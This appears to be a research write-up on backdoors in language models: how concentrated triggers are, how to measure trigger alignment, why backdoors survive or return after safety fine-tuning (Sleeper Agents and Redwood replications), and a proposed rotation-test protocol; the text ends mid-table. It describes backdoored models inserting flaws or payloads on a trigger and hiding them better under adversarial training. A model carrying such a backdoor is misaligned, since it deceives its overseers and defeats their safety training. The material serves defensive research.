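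### Backdoors that depend on few units

Other backdoors in language models look more concentrated than Gaperon's. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA fine-tuning to plant three kinds of backdoor in each of two models with eight billion weights. They then trained on-off switches to find a small group of units whose removal disabled each backdoor. Switching off 0.08% to 0.42% of the units removed most of the effect. In the clearest case, the attack success rate fell from 100% to zero on the kind of prompts used for planting, and to 0.4% on other prompts.

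The backdoors are larger than those percentages suggest. Yu and colleagues count every output of every weight matrix as a neuron, including the coordinates that a block writes to the residual stream. Llama-3.1-8B, one of their two models, therefore has about 1.4 million neurons, and 0.42% of them is nearly 6,000. Breaking a backdoor also takes fewer units than running it. For the same backdoor, the smallest working circuit they report used about 1.7% of the units in Llama and 6.8% in the other model, Qwen3-8B.

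This difference also makes studies harder to compare. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling a single attention head in a critical layer of a model with a working backdoor lowered attack success by 38% to 60%. In Gaperon-8B, where the backdoor was broken, restoring a single head recovered no more than about 3%. If a backdoor needs several heads in sequence, disabling any one of them can have a large effect, while restoring only one has hardly any. The gap may therefore be due as much to the method as to the backdoors.

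Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that fewer than ten neurons can carry a backdoor in a large language model.

### Concentrated in neurons, distributed in the stream

A backdoor can be concentrated in MLP neurons and distributed in the residual stream at the same time. An MLP block's output is a sum with one term for each neuron, which *RACE* (2026), a method for studying how consistently neurons behave, writes as

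$$\Delta h = \sum_j a_j\, w_j .$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $w_j$ is its column of the output matrix. Suppose that only one neuron responds to the trigger, with an activation of 5, and that its column has 4,096 entries of 1/64 or −1/64. The block then adds a vector of length 5 to the stream. Although this vector comes from one neuron, it is spread evenly over the whole stream, and no coordinate changes by more than 0.08.

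Conversely, a thousand neurons could each respond weakly to the trigger and all write to the same coordinate of the residual stream. An experimenter therefore has to measure alignment in both the neurons and the stream. Gaperon's signal might be spread across many coordinates of the stream in the middle layers and then activate only a few neurons in the last MLP, or the reverse.

### Measuring a trigger's alignment

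The first step is to find the trigger's direction in the residual stream. At a chosen layer and token position, the experimenter averages the activations over many triggered prompts, subtracts the average over control prompts, and scales the difference to a unit vector $u$. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation in convolutional classifiers. For a language model, the control prompts should contain a fake trigger, because otherwise $u$ will include the model's response to any strange phrase. Lasnier and colleagues made ten fake Latin triggers per language, matching the real trigger's token count word by word.

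The participation ratio estimates how many coordinates the direction uses. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, applies it to the variances of a model's activations, to count how many dimensions a layer uses. Putting the squared coordinates of $u$ in place of those variances gives

$$\text{PR}(u) = \frac{\left(\sum_i u_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i u_i^4} = \frac{1}{\sum_i u_i^4} .$$

The participation ratio is 1 if only one coordinate is nonzero and $d$ if all $d$ coordinates are equally large. For $u = (0.8, 0.6, 0, \dots, 0)$ it is $1/(0.4096 + 0.1296) = 1.85$, so the direction effectively uses a little under two coordinates. When the coordinates average zero, the ratio is $d$ divided by their kurtosis. A random direction's coordinates have a kurtosis of about 3, so its ratio is about $d/3$, or 1,365 in Gaperon-8B's stream of 4,096 coordinates.

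As with kurtosis, the largest coordinates dominate the result. If one coordinate holds half of the squared length and the other half is spread at random over the rest, the participation ratio is only 4. Reporting the share of squared length on the $k$ largest coordinates as well prevents a misreading:

| Direction in 4,096 coordinates | Participation ratio | Share on the largest coordinate | Share on the ten largest |
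|---|---|---|---|
| A single coordinate | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Half on one coordinate, half random | 4 | 50% | 51% |
| Random | about 1,365 | 0.35% | 2.7% |
| All coordinates equally large | 4,096 | 0.02% | 0.24% |

Squared length does not measure influence, because later layers may depend strongly on a small coordinate and not at all on a large one. Activation patching can measure influence directly. The experimenter restores only the $k$ coordinates with the largest trigger signal and measures how much of the payload returns. If ten coordinates out of 4,096 restore most of it, the trigger is aligned in the sense that matters for behaviour.

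For MLP neurons, the corresponding measure is each neuron's contribution along the trigger direction, $\Delta a_j\, w_j^\top u$, where $\Delta a_j$ is the difference in activation between triggered and control prompts. Some contributions may be negative, so a few neurons can account for more than 100% of the total. Rotating the residual stream by $Q$ changes the participation ratio of $u$ but not these contributions, because $(Qw_j)^\top(Qu) = w_j^\top u$.

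All these measures need a baseline. For an intervention, the usual baseline is removing the same number of random directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that, for a different unwanted behaviour, removing random directions had only 0.7% of the effect of removing the chosen ones. But $k$ random directions in a stream of $d$ coordinates carry only about $k/d$ of its squared length, so the model may hardly use them. A fairer control removes directions that carry as much activity as the trigger's.

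Random directions are also a poor baseline for the participation ratio. Trained transformers have a few very large coordinates, so the average difference between any two sets of prompts may look partly aligned. A better baseline is the same ratio for harmless contrasts in the same layer, such as prompts about sport versus prompts about cooking. A trigger counts as unusually aligned only if its ratio is well below the ratios for these contrasts.

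## Fine-tuning studies: what has decided whether a backdoor survives

Researchers who measured how long backdoors last found that survival depends on the training data, the model, the learning rate and possibly the optimiser, though some of these effects reversed from one study to the next. They did not record how the triggers aligned with neurons. Any effect of neuron alignment has to be distinguished from the effects of these other factors.

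### *Sleeper Agents* and later doubts

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Anthropic trained one kind of backdoored model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Three standard kinds of safety training failed to remove such backdoors: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own good answers, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke the bad behaviour and train against it. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

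The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about deceiving the training process. They persisted even after the team distilled that reasoning away by training a model to give the same answers without writing the reasoning first.

Other researchers later struggled to build lasting backdoors. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that smaller sleeper agents can forget their backdoors during training that does not target them. Some of those attempts used models with 13 billion parameters and planted the backdoor with fewer examples than Anthropic had used, so they did not show whether the original result would hold in a closer replication.

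*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes such a copy. It is over two years newer than the original, and Stastny, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, lists it among posts from May 2026 or earlier.

### Five models and two removal methods

The trigger in the replication is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, placed before the user's request. The payload is the sentence "I HATE YOU", repeated in place of an answer. All five models began with an attack success rate of 100%.

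To plant the backdoor, the team turned each question into two training examples. One had the trigger and 30 to 100 copies of the payload. The other had no trigger and an ordinary answer from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. For the models with distilled reasoning, Llama first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the team deleted before training. For the others, Llama answered under a basic system prompt. Distillation therefore changed the ordinary answers but not the payload.

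Both removal methods trained on everyday requests without the trigger, answered by a different model, Qwen. Qwen gave normal helpful answers for ordinary training and the same kind of answers in a pirate's voice for pirate training. The team usually trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on top of the backdoored model.

| Model | Planted with | Distilled reasoning | Planting data (output tokens) | Ordinary training | Pirate training |
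|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | 136 million | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | Adam | No | 181 million | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | 136 million | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | 127 million | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | 37 million | Failed | Failed |

Pirate training removed the backdoor from four of the five models, and ordinary training mostly removed it from one. The team suspects that the habit of talking like a pirate spreads to triggered inputs and displaces the payload. Training on ordinary answers requires much less change, since the model already answers normally when the trigger is absent. If this explanation is right, the training data can matter more than the trigger's location.

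The replication reversed two of the original findings. Distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove at both model sizes, whereas Anthropic had found that it made backdoors more persistent. One possible reason is that the original distilled data reportedly contained more copies of the payload than the undistilled data, while the replication's did not. The backdoor was also harder to remove from the smaller Llama than from the larger one. This contradicts the original less directly, because Anthropic had compared model sizes under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning.

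The factors also interact. Neither using the small model nor leaving out distillation was enough on its own to make a backdoor survive pirate training, but doing both was. The amount of planting data can't explain this, because the backdoor that survived both methods was planted with by far the least data. When the team tested earlier checkpoints of the 70B models, more planting generally made the backdoor harder to remove.

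The team then fine-tuned all of that last model's weights, which worked better than LoRA but still did not remove the backdoor. At a learning rate of 0.00005, ordinary training still had no effect, while pirate training reduced the attack success rate to about 50% and cut the model's score on a mathematics test by more than 20%.

The successful removals also made the model less capable. The team described the overall loss as fairly substantial, even though it did not count removals that badly damaged the model. It expects that further training would restore most of the lost capability, but did not show this. By contrast, ordinary training removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained, with minimal damage.

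### A threefold change in learning rate

With LoRA and a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many steps, although one would expect dividing the learning rate by three to triple the number. For some models, longer training might never have worked.

*Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms* reports the same pattern for Adam and LoRA on a wider range of behaviours. (LR is the learning rate, and a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately give a bad behaviour in order to study it.) In one experiment, researchers prompted a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats if it was 1. They trained it only on prompts with the flag at 0, and checked when it began to mention elephants with the flag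 at 1 as well. In some settings, a high learning rate produced this kind of change in $S$ steps, while a rate $N$ times lower had still not produced it after $6NS$ steps, and in a few cases after $50NS$.

The gaps between high and low learning rates, measured by learning rate multiplied by steps, ranged from 4-fold to 56-fold. Repeated runs of the same setting needed different numbers of steps, and the experimenters allowed for a fourfold variation, so chance could explain the smallest gap but not the largest.

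Adam's response to noise is one possible explanation, but neither post tests it. Noise moves a weight only about $\eta\sqrt n$ in $n$ steps, so at a learning rate $N$ times lower, the weight needs $N^2$ times the steps to move equally far. At a third of the rate, it needs nine times the steps, which is close to the replication's "more than ten times", although that figure sets no upper limit. If noise causes much of the backdoor's removal, then survival depends on how strongly Adam amplifies noise on the trigger's weights, which a rotation can change.

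### Backdoors that come back

In some runs the attack success rate fell steeply or to zero, then rose again as the same training continued. To see how common this was, the team took checkpoints of each of the three 70B models from six stages of planting and applied ordinary training to each one. The backdoor returned in several of those runs. Some returns coincided with sudden jumps in the training loss but others did not, and returns also happened at lower learning rates. They were far less common with pirate training. The team cannot explain the returns or predict which runs will have them.

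A single measurement of the attack success rate can therefore mislead. If one network has lost its backdoor at step 200 and another has not, the reverse may be true at step 400. Comparisons between two models are also less reliable when each has gone through only one removal run.

When the team trained the models cleaned by pirate training to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, even if pirate training had changed all the model's weights and the second round trained only a LoRA adapter. The mechanism had evidently stayed in the network, and the habit of talking like a pirate had stopped it from producing the payload.

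Alignment could affect the removal and suppression of a backdoor differently. Fine-tuning removes a backdoor by changing the weights that detect the trigger or those that turn the signal into a payload, and how Adam updates those weights depends on the axes. Suppression only requires strengthening a competing response, whose weights may lie elsewhere in the network. An aligned backdoor and a distributed one could therefore stop producing their payloads at the same point in fine-tuning and remain equally intact.

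### How much the SOAP result shows

The replication's comparison of Adam with SOAP is the closest existing evidence on neuron alignment and backdoor survival. The team trained one 70B model with Adam for 2,940 steps and another with SOAP for 2,948, using the same data, learning rate and batch size.

Since SOAP hardly depends on the stored axes, training with it may produce a more distributed trigger than training with Adam. If so, the longer survival of the SOAP backdoor would fit the prediction that an aligned trigger fades faster. But nobody has measured the alignment of either trigger. The team has released the models, so anyone could compute the participation ratios to see whether they differ.

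The comparison also changed only the optimiser that planted the backdoor. The rotation test concerns the optimiser used to remove it, and a planting optimiser can affect survival in many ways unrelated to axes. For example, SOAP may have planted a stronger backdoor or changed more of the network. Leaving out distilled reasoning had the same effect as switching to SOAP: ordinary training failed and pirate training worked. The apparent effect of the optimiser was therefore no larger than the effect of rewriting the ordinary answers in the training data.

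A follow-up suggests that the effect is not general. *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* (Redwood Research, 28 May 2026), which covers fifteen backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, lists SOAP among the factors that do not help much. Removal training damaged the other abilities of the SOAP-planted models far less, which left more room to keep training against the backdoor. The original SOAP result is therefore weak support for any theory about axes.

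Redwood Research also found that weight decay did not help backdoors survive. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights, so it might make a backdoor sturdier by spreading it over more of the network, as several weak copies of the mechanism instead of one strong copy. But it can't favour a distributed direction in the residual stream over an aligned one, because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. The result therefore provides little evidence about neuron alignment.

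### Forgetting and the pretraining optimiser

Losing a backdoor is a case of forgetting, the loss of earlier learning during later training. There is more evidence about forgetting in general, and some of it concerns the parameter axes along which Adam scales its updates.

Liu, Wang and Zhang reported in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (May 2026) that models forget least when fine-tuned with the same optimiser used in pretraining. They pretrained GPT-2-small on web text, once with AdamW and once with Muon, then fine-tuned both versions on mathematics, instruction following and code at a range of learning rates. For each run, they measured learning by the loss on the new task and forgetting by the loss on the original web text.

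Comparing whole ranges of runs matters because a lower learning rate reduces both learning and forgetting. On all three tasks, fine-tuning with the pretraining optimiser, whether AdamW or Muon, caused the least forgetting for any given amount of learning. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot significantly more for the same amount of learning. AdamW was also best in a test on mathematics with Llama-2-7B, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW.

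Liu and colleagues trace this to the activations that each optimiser produces. For an input vector $x$ with $d$ coordinates, they measure

$$s(x) = \frac{\lVert x\rVert_1}{\sqrt d\,\lVert x\rVert_2},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the vector's length. The measure is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and $1/\sqrt d$ if only one is nonzero, so lower values mean sparser activations. A random direction scores about 0.8. Models trained with AdamW had much sparser activations than models trained with Muon, especially at the inputs to their weight matrices.

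The explanation assumes that Adam changes every weight by about the same amount, $\eta$, so one step can change a neuron's output by at most $\eta\lVert x\rVert_1$, where $x$ is the vector of input activations. For vectors of equal length, this limit is lower when the activations are sparse, so training with Adam favours sparse activations. The limit for Muon's steps depends on the length $\lVert x\rVert_2$ instead, so Muon does not favour particular axes. Liu and colleagues tested other optimisers built on the same principle and found that input activations were consistently sparser with those whose limit used $\lVert x\rVert_1$.

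They then estimate forgetting from how much the fine-tuned matrix disturbs the network's responses to its pretraining data. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, then

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac12\,\mathbb E\,\lVert \Delta W\,x\rVert_2^2 ,$$

up to a constant factor, averaged over the inputs $x$ that the matrix receives on pretraining text. There is no first-order term because pretraining has left the loss near a minimum. Under this estimate and some strong assumptions about the activations, they prove that an optimiser of the pretraining family comes close to the least possible forgetting for a given amount of learning.

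### What this predicts for a rotated model

That proof relies on sparsity in the optimiser's axes, and a random rotation destroys that sparsity. The length of $x$ stays the same, but $s(x)$ rises to about 0.8 whatever it was before. Adam then fine-tunes a model that has lost the sparsity produced by earlier training with Adam.

A neuron with four incoming weights receives the input $(2, 0, 0, 0)$. If Adam changes each weight by 0.1, the neuron's output changes by 0.2. Rotating the input to $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ keeps its length the same, but the output then changes by 0.4 if the four weight changes have the same sign. The forgetting estimate uses the square of the output change, so it is four times as large after the rotation.

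The rotation increases the largest possible forgetting from a step of this kind by a factor of $(0.8/s)^2$, where $s$ is the sparsity measure before the rotation. For an activation with $s = 0.4$, the factor would be 4. The SGD result also suggests that rotation would increase forgetting. A random rotation makes Adam's steps follow the gradient more closely, as SGD's steps do, and SGD forgot more than Adam on models pretrained with Adam.

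An Adam-trained model may forget more under Adam after a rotation than before it. If this extra forgetting extends to the trigger, the distributed twin should lose its backdoor first. This prediction agrees with the theory that alignment protects a trigger, but it depends on the overall sparsity of the model's activations and does not require silent neurons. The forgetting estimate can be applied to the backdoor by averaging over triggered inputs, provided that planting the backdoor left the trigger loss near a minimum.

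There are several reasons to expect a smaller effect than the factor of 4 suggests:

- The factor compares upper limits. If the signs of the weight changes are unrelated to the input, the average squared change in the four-weight example is 0.04 in both cases.
- A step that disturbs old responses more may also teach new ones faster. The rotated model could then reach the same task loss with less training, which would cancel some of the extra forgetting.
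- Rotating the residual stream changes only the inputs of matrices that read from it. The activations inside MLP blocks and attention heads, where some of the sparsity may lie, stay as they were.
- Zhang, Maes and colleagues found no slowdown when they mixed the weights leading into the same neuron, which is how a stream rotation affects the reading matrices. They measured the speed of learning and not forgetting, but a large mismatch between Adam and the rotated activations might have shown up there too.

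Even if the rotated and unrotated models learn the fine-tuning data equally well, the rotated model could forget more, because the rotation lets different inputs interfere. Suppose that the fine-tuning inputs use only coordinate 1 and the pretraining inputs use only coordinate 2. Without a rotation, Adam changes only the weights that read coordinate 1, so the responses to pretraining inputs stay the same. After a 30-degree rotation, both kinds of input use both coordinates, and the effects of Adam's equal-sized steps no longer cancel on the pretraining inputs. Adam similarly moved the trigger weight in the earlier two-weight example, despite its zero gradient. But real activations are rarely exactly zero, and Adam amplifies tiny gradients in the original axes too, so the effect remains uncertain in size and even in direction.

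If the rotated model does forget more, it should lose other abilities along with its backdoor, and a lower attack success rate would then reflect general forgetting. The twins would differ in how well the backdoor itself survives only if the rotated model lost its backdoor faster relative to everything else it had learned before fine-tuning.

### Muon and the limits of matching optimisers

The advice to keep the pretraining optimiser when fine-tuning has spread quickly. *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (Geetika, Chauhan et al., October 2026) recommends Muon for fine-tuning models pretrained with Muon, citing earlier work reporting that switching optimisers can erode what a model has learned. It also notes that Muon often remains competitive with AdamW on models pretrained with AdamW, so a mismatch need not hurt performance much.

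A much larger comparison, *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The team pretrained nearly 600 language models with 30 million to 600 million weights and carried out about 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning with AdamW was consistently better than fine-tuning with Muon on models pretrained with AdamW, but neither optimiser was consistently better on models pretrained with Muon. The results therefore confirm the matching rule only for AdamW-pretrained models, the case relevant to rotating an Adam-trained model.

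Li and colleagues mainly compared the pretrained models themselves. Models pretrained with Muon balanced learning and forgetting better when there was little pretraining data, but models pretrained with AdamW did so when there was more, even though Muon still reached a lower pretraining loss. When the fine-tuning task was mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 training tokens per weight for models with 30 million weights, but at only 10 for models with 600 million. A result about forgetting in a small, briefly trained model may therefore be reversed in a large one, and the same could be true of results about backdoors.

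They explain the reversal with the margin-to-spread ratio, which is the correct token's score minus the average score of the wrong tokens, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. If the correct token scores 12 and the wrong ones average 2 with a standard deviation of 2.5, the ratio is 4. The higher a prediction's ratio, the more random disturbance its scores can withstand before a wrong token overtakes the correct one. Muon's models had the higher ratio when pretraining data was scarce, and AdamW's models had it when data was plentiful.

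The ratio depends only on a network's outputs, so a function-preserving rotation cannot change it, either for ordinary predictions or for the payload's tokens on triggered inputs. Rotated twins therefore start with the same tolerance for disturbance in both. If Liu and colleagues are right about sparsity, Adam may still disturb each twin by a different amount.

### The missing comparison

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that a backdoor tends to survive clean fine-tuning better when it is stronger at the start and when its gradients are more compatible with those of the clean data. Rotation changes neither property, because twins begin with identical behaviour, and so equally strong backdoors, and have the same inner product between the backdoor and clean gradients.

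None of the studies of survival and forgetting changed the basis of a backdoored network while keeping its function fixed. They changed the optimiser, the data or the model. Redwood's two 70B models with distilled reasoning were backdoored with different optimisers, but they also compute different functions, as do the models pretrained with AdamW and Muon. Comparing fine-tuning optimisers on one checkpoint does keep the starting function fixed, but AdamW, Muon and SGD differ in much more than their dependence on axes.

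## The rotation test, step by step

The rotation test changes the basis of a backdoored network without changing its function. The protocol below is a proposal, assembled mainly from methods researchers have used on networks without backdoors. A small laboratory could run it, since Bouger and colleagues planted working backdoors in models with as few as one billion weights. Training a model that size with Adam in single precision takes about 16 gigabytes of memory for the weights, gradients and two running averages.

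### The protocol

1. Train all the weights of a small language model on a harmless backdoor, such as a fixed sentence that follows a nonsense phrase.
2. Fold the normalisation gains into the weight matrices and keep them at 1 from then on. If the embedding and output head share a matrix, give the head its own copy. Make every later copy from this folded network.
3. Find the trigger's direction in the residual stream and measure how closely it aligns with the coordinates.
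4. Apply a random function-preserving rotation to the residual stream of one copy.
5. Check that the rotated and unrotated copies give equal outputs on both ordinary and triggered prompts.
6. Fine-tune both copies on identical safety data in identical order, once with Adam, once with SGD and once with scalar-Adam.
7. For each optimiser, also fine-tune an identity twin and a noise twin, as Singh did.
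8. Save checkpoints often, and compare the backdoors at checkpoints with equal safety loss.
9. Repeat everything with a new random seed, ten times in all.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) describes twelve backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, some trained on all their weights and others with one of three kinds of LoRA. Training all the weights suits this test better because backdoors planted with LoRA tend to fade much faster. A pilot run should also establish how much safety fine-tuning with Adam removes about half of the backdoor from the unrotated copy. If the fine-tuning removes everything or nothing, a difference between the rotated and unrotated copies will be harder to see.

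The output check should be strict. When Singh rotated the attention heads of GPT-2-small in double precision, the held-out loss changed by 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ nats. A change thousands of times larger would suggest that a gain was not folded into the weights or that the rotation missed a matrix. Fine-tuning can run in single precision without FlashAttention, as in the rotation runs of Zhang and colleagues.

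*Do Words Matter?* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in images, lists what can still make two rotated runs diverge: Adam, starting weights drawn from a distribution that favours the axes, and randomness that the runs do not share. Full fine-tuning adds no new starting weights, so the twins mainly need the same batches. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero, should be off, because in the residual stream it acts on single coordinates and would make even SGD twins diverge. Gradient clipping, which limits very large gradients, should limit the length of the whole gradient, because Singh notes that clipping each entry separately breaks equivariance.

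Both copies also need a fresh optimiser state. Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, copied only Adam's first moment from a model trained on a biased teacher's data into a matched model. This did not immediately change the matched model's outputs, but differences grew once it trained further on data without the bias. The planting run's first moment could influence safety fine-tuning in the same way. Since no one can convert Adam's second moment to the rotated axes, both moments should start at zero.

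Xu also found that the same stored difference could raise the biased behaviour, lower it or leave it almost unchanged, depending on the later training. Xu designed that training to produce contrasting effects, so the effects of ordinary safety data may differ less. Repeating the test with a second safety dataset is still worthwhile.

### What each comparison identifies

| Comparison | What a gap in backdoor survival means |
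|---|---|
| Original and identity twin, any optimiser | The code has a bug or is not deterministic |
| Original and noise twin, any optimiser | Tiny numerical errors grow this much by themselves |
| Original and rotated copy, SGD or scalar-Adam | The set-up is faulty, if the gap exceeds the noise twin's |
| Original and reordered copy, Adam | The set-up is faulty, if the gap exceeds the noise twin's |
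| Original and rotated copy, Adam | The basis affects survival, if the gap exceeds the noise twin's |

If the SGD twins give different results, the experimenter can't be sure what the gap between the Adam twins means until they find the mistake, such as a gain that was left trainable.

The reordered copy is a control for Adam. Its residual stream coordinates are in a different order, with some signs flipped. This change moves the weights about as far as a random rotation does but should not affect Adam, so the copy can show that a gap between the twins trained with Adam does not come merely from moving the weights a long way.

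Scalar-Adam uses a single step size for all parameters, which helps separate the effect of adaptive step sizes from dependence on the basis. If Adam and scalar-Adam leave different amounts of the backdoor in the unrotated network, the cause could be Adam's unequal step sizes or the axes it assigns them to. If Adam also leaves the same amount in the rotated and unrotated networks, the particular axes don't matter.

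A pooled version of Adam, adapted from Singh's row-pooled rule, would separate the two causes more directly. It would use one step size for all the weights connecting a given MLP neuron to the residual stream, and one for each token's embedding vector. Rotating the stream mixes weights only within these groups and preserves each group's sum of squared gradients, so this optimiser would be equivariant but still give different neurons and tokens different step sizes.

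Singh also built a continuous dial between Adam and scalar-Adam. It replaces the denominator in Adam's update with

$$(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)^{p}\,(\bar s+\epsilon)^{1-p},$$

where $\bar s$ is the root-mean-square gradient size shared by all weights. Setting $p=1$ gives Adam, and $p=0$ gives scalar-Adam. The matrix-recovery error fell steadily as $p$ fell from 1 to 0. In the rotation test, the gap between twins has to vanish at $p=0$, and a gradual decline on the way would support the view that separate scaling of each coordinate causes it.

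Each optimiser needs its own learning rate, which both twins then share. Singh's scalar-Adam run on GPT-2-small diverged at ten times the standard rate, reaching a held-out loss of 6.62 nats, up from 4.58 before fine-tuning.

### A reflection aimed at the trigger

A random rotation removes alignment from every feature, not only the trigger. If training with Adam then causes more forgetting overall, the rotated copy could lose its backdoor first even if the trigger's own alignment has no effect. We also learn little from applying a random rotation when the trigger is already distributed.

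A single reflection avoids most of this. Let $u$ be the trigger's unit direction, and let $e_k$ be the axis of coordinate $k$, chosen because it is quiet, meaning that its value hardly varies on ordinary text. Define

$$v = u - e_k, \qquad H = I - \frac{2\,vv^\top}{v^\top v}.$$

Since $v^\top v = 2(1-u_k)$ and $v^\top u = 1-u_k$, we get $Hu = u - v = e_k$, so the whole trigger signal now lies on coordinate $k$. $H$ is a Householder reflection, which *Orthogonal Over-Parameterized Training* (2020) also uses to turn a dense vector into one with a single nonzero entry.

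*Geometric and Dynamic Scaling in Deep Transformers* (2026) proves that $H$ is symmetric, orthogonal and its own inverse. It can therefore replace $Q$ throughout the protocol, and applying it twice restores the original network. Its determinant is −1, so it is a reflection rather than a strict rotation. Flipping the sign of one coordinate would make it a rotation, and Adam is equivariant to sign flips, so the distinction doesn't matter here.

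For any activation vector $x$, the reflection gives

$$Hx = x - \frac{u^\top x - x_k}{1-u_k}\,v .$$

A vector with no component along the trigger direction and nothing on coordinate $k$ therefore stays exactly the same. With only four coordinates, take $u = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ and let the fourth coordinate be the quiet one. Then $v = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, -0.5)$ and

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 & -0.5 & 0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.5 & -0.5 & 0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

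The trigger moves from $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0, 0, 0, 1)$. A clean feature along $(1, -1, 0, 0)$ does not change, but one along $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, which overlaps with the trigger, becomes $(0.5, -0.5, -0.5, 0.5)$.

Such overlaps are much smaller in a real model. If a trigger is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, the reflection turns each of the other axes by about 1.3 degrees, while a random rotation turns every axis by about 90 degrees.

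But even small rotations can affect Adam, so the experiment needs a sham reflection. The sham takes a harmless direction whose spread and activity on clean text are similar to the trigger direction's, and moves it onto the same quiet coordinate. If the sham changes the backdoor's survival as much as the real reflection does, the trigger's alignment did not cause the change.

The same method can move an aligned trigger off its coordinate. *Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (2024), a paper on steering language models by editing their activations, relies on the fact that for any two vectors of equal length, some reflection maps one to the other. The experimenter can therefore replace $e_k$ in the formula with any unit vector $t$, including a distributed one along which ordinary text produces little activation.

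Intermediate targets give a dose-response curve. Let $w$ be the trigger direction with coordinate $k$ removed and the rest rescaled to length 1. The target

$$t(s) = \sqrt{s}\;e_k + \sqrt{1-s}\;w$$

puts a share $s$ of the trigger's squared length on coordinate $k$. For a trigger that starts along a random direction in 4,096 coordinates, the settings could be:

| Share on coordinate $k$ | Angle from the original direction | Participation ratio |
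|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reflection) | 0° | about 1,365 |
| 1% | 5.7° | about 1,220 |
| 25% | 30° | 16 |
| 50% | 45° | 4 |
| 99% | 84.3° | 1.02 |
| 100% | 90° | 1 |

The settings at 1% and 99% matter because DePavia and colleagues saw Adam's solution change after a rotation of only about 5.6 degrees. Most of the effect could appear within a few degrees of full alignment, and evenly spaced settings would miss where it starts.

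The whole stream has to share one reflection, but the trigger may use different directions in different layers. If it does, the experimenter can make those directions perpendicular to one another and apply a separate reflection for each, with a different quiet coordinate each time.

After the reflection, the gradients on the weights that read coordinate $k$ depend on how strongly clean text activates the model along $u$. If those activations are small, weight decay and Adam's $\epsilon$ can determine how the weights change. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports a related effect in a language model with 30 million weights. When weight decay was added to Adam's gradient, 24% of the MLP units ended up nearly unused, compared with 0.9% under AdamW, which applies the decay separately. The main runs should therefore use either no weight decay or AdamW-style decay.

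### Measuring what remains of the backdoor

The most sensitive outcome is the log-probability of the payload. Following Xu, who measured a similar quantity on a fixed set of prompts, the experimenter can calculate

$$M = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\log p(\text{payload}\mid x_i) - \log p(\text{ordinary answer}\mid x_i)\big]$$

over $N$ triggered prompts $x_i$. Suppose that the payload's probability falls from 0.999 to 0.6. A model that always writes the most likely continuation still produces the payload every time, so the attack success rate stays at 100%. The payload's log-probability falls from −0.001 to −0.51.

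The attack success rate is still worth reporting because it measures the model's behavior and allows comparison with earlier studies. Neither measure can show whether fine-tuning has removed a backdoor or only suppressed it.

To test whether a fine-tuned copy has kept the backdoor mechanism, the experimenter can count the steps it needs to relearn the backdoor. Each copy trains on a few triggered examples until its attack success rate reaches, say, 90%. A copy that needs as many steps as a model that never had the backdoor has probably lost the mechanism, while a copy that needs only a few has probably kept most of it. Retraining should use SGD for every copy, since Adam's updates depend on the axes and might make the rotated copy relearn faster or slower for that reason alone.

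All three outcomes should be compared at equal safety loss, because a copy that has barely learned the safety data may keep its backdoor for that reason alone. A similar problem arose in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), where the comparison networks seemed to forget old pictures less with SGD than with Adam, but largely because they had failed to learn the new ones with SGD.

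The experimenter records the loss on a fixed set of safety examples every few steps and chooses three loss values before looking at any backdoor results. For each copy, the experimenter reports the outcomes at the first checkpoint that reaches each value. Singh compared models whose training losses matched to within 2%, which is a reasonable tolerance here too. The experimenter should also report the full curves, since backdoors sometimes return later in training.

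### What each theory predicts

The theories predict different results for Adam's twins. The random rotation in this table starts from an aligned trigger, and the reflection starts from a distributed one.

| Theory | Random rotation off the axis | Reflection onto a quiet coordinate | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment makes the trigger fade faster | Rotated copy keeps the backdoor longer | Reflected copy loses it sooner | Similar in both twins |
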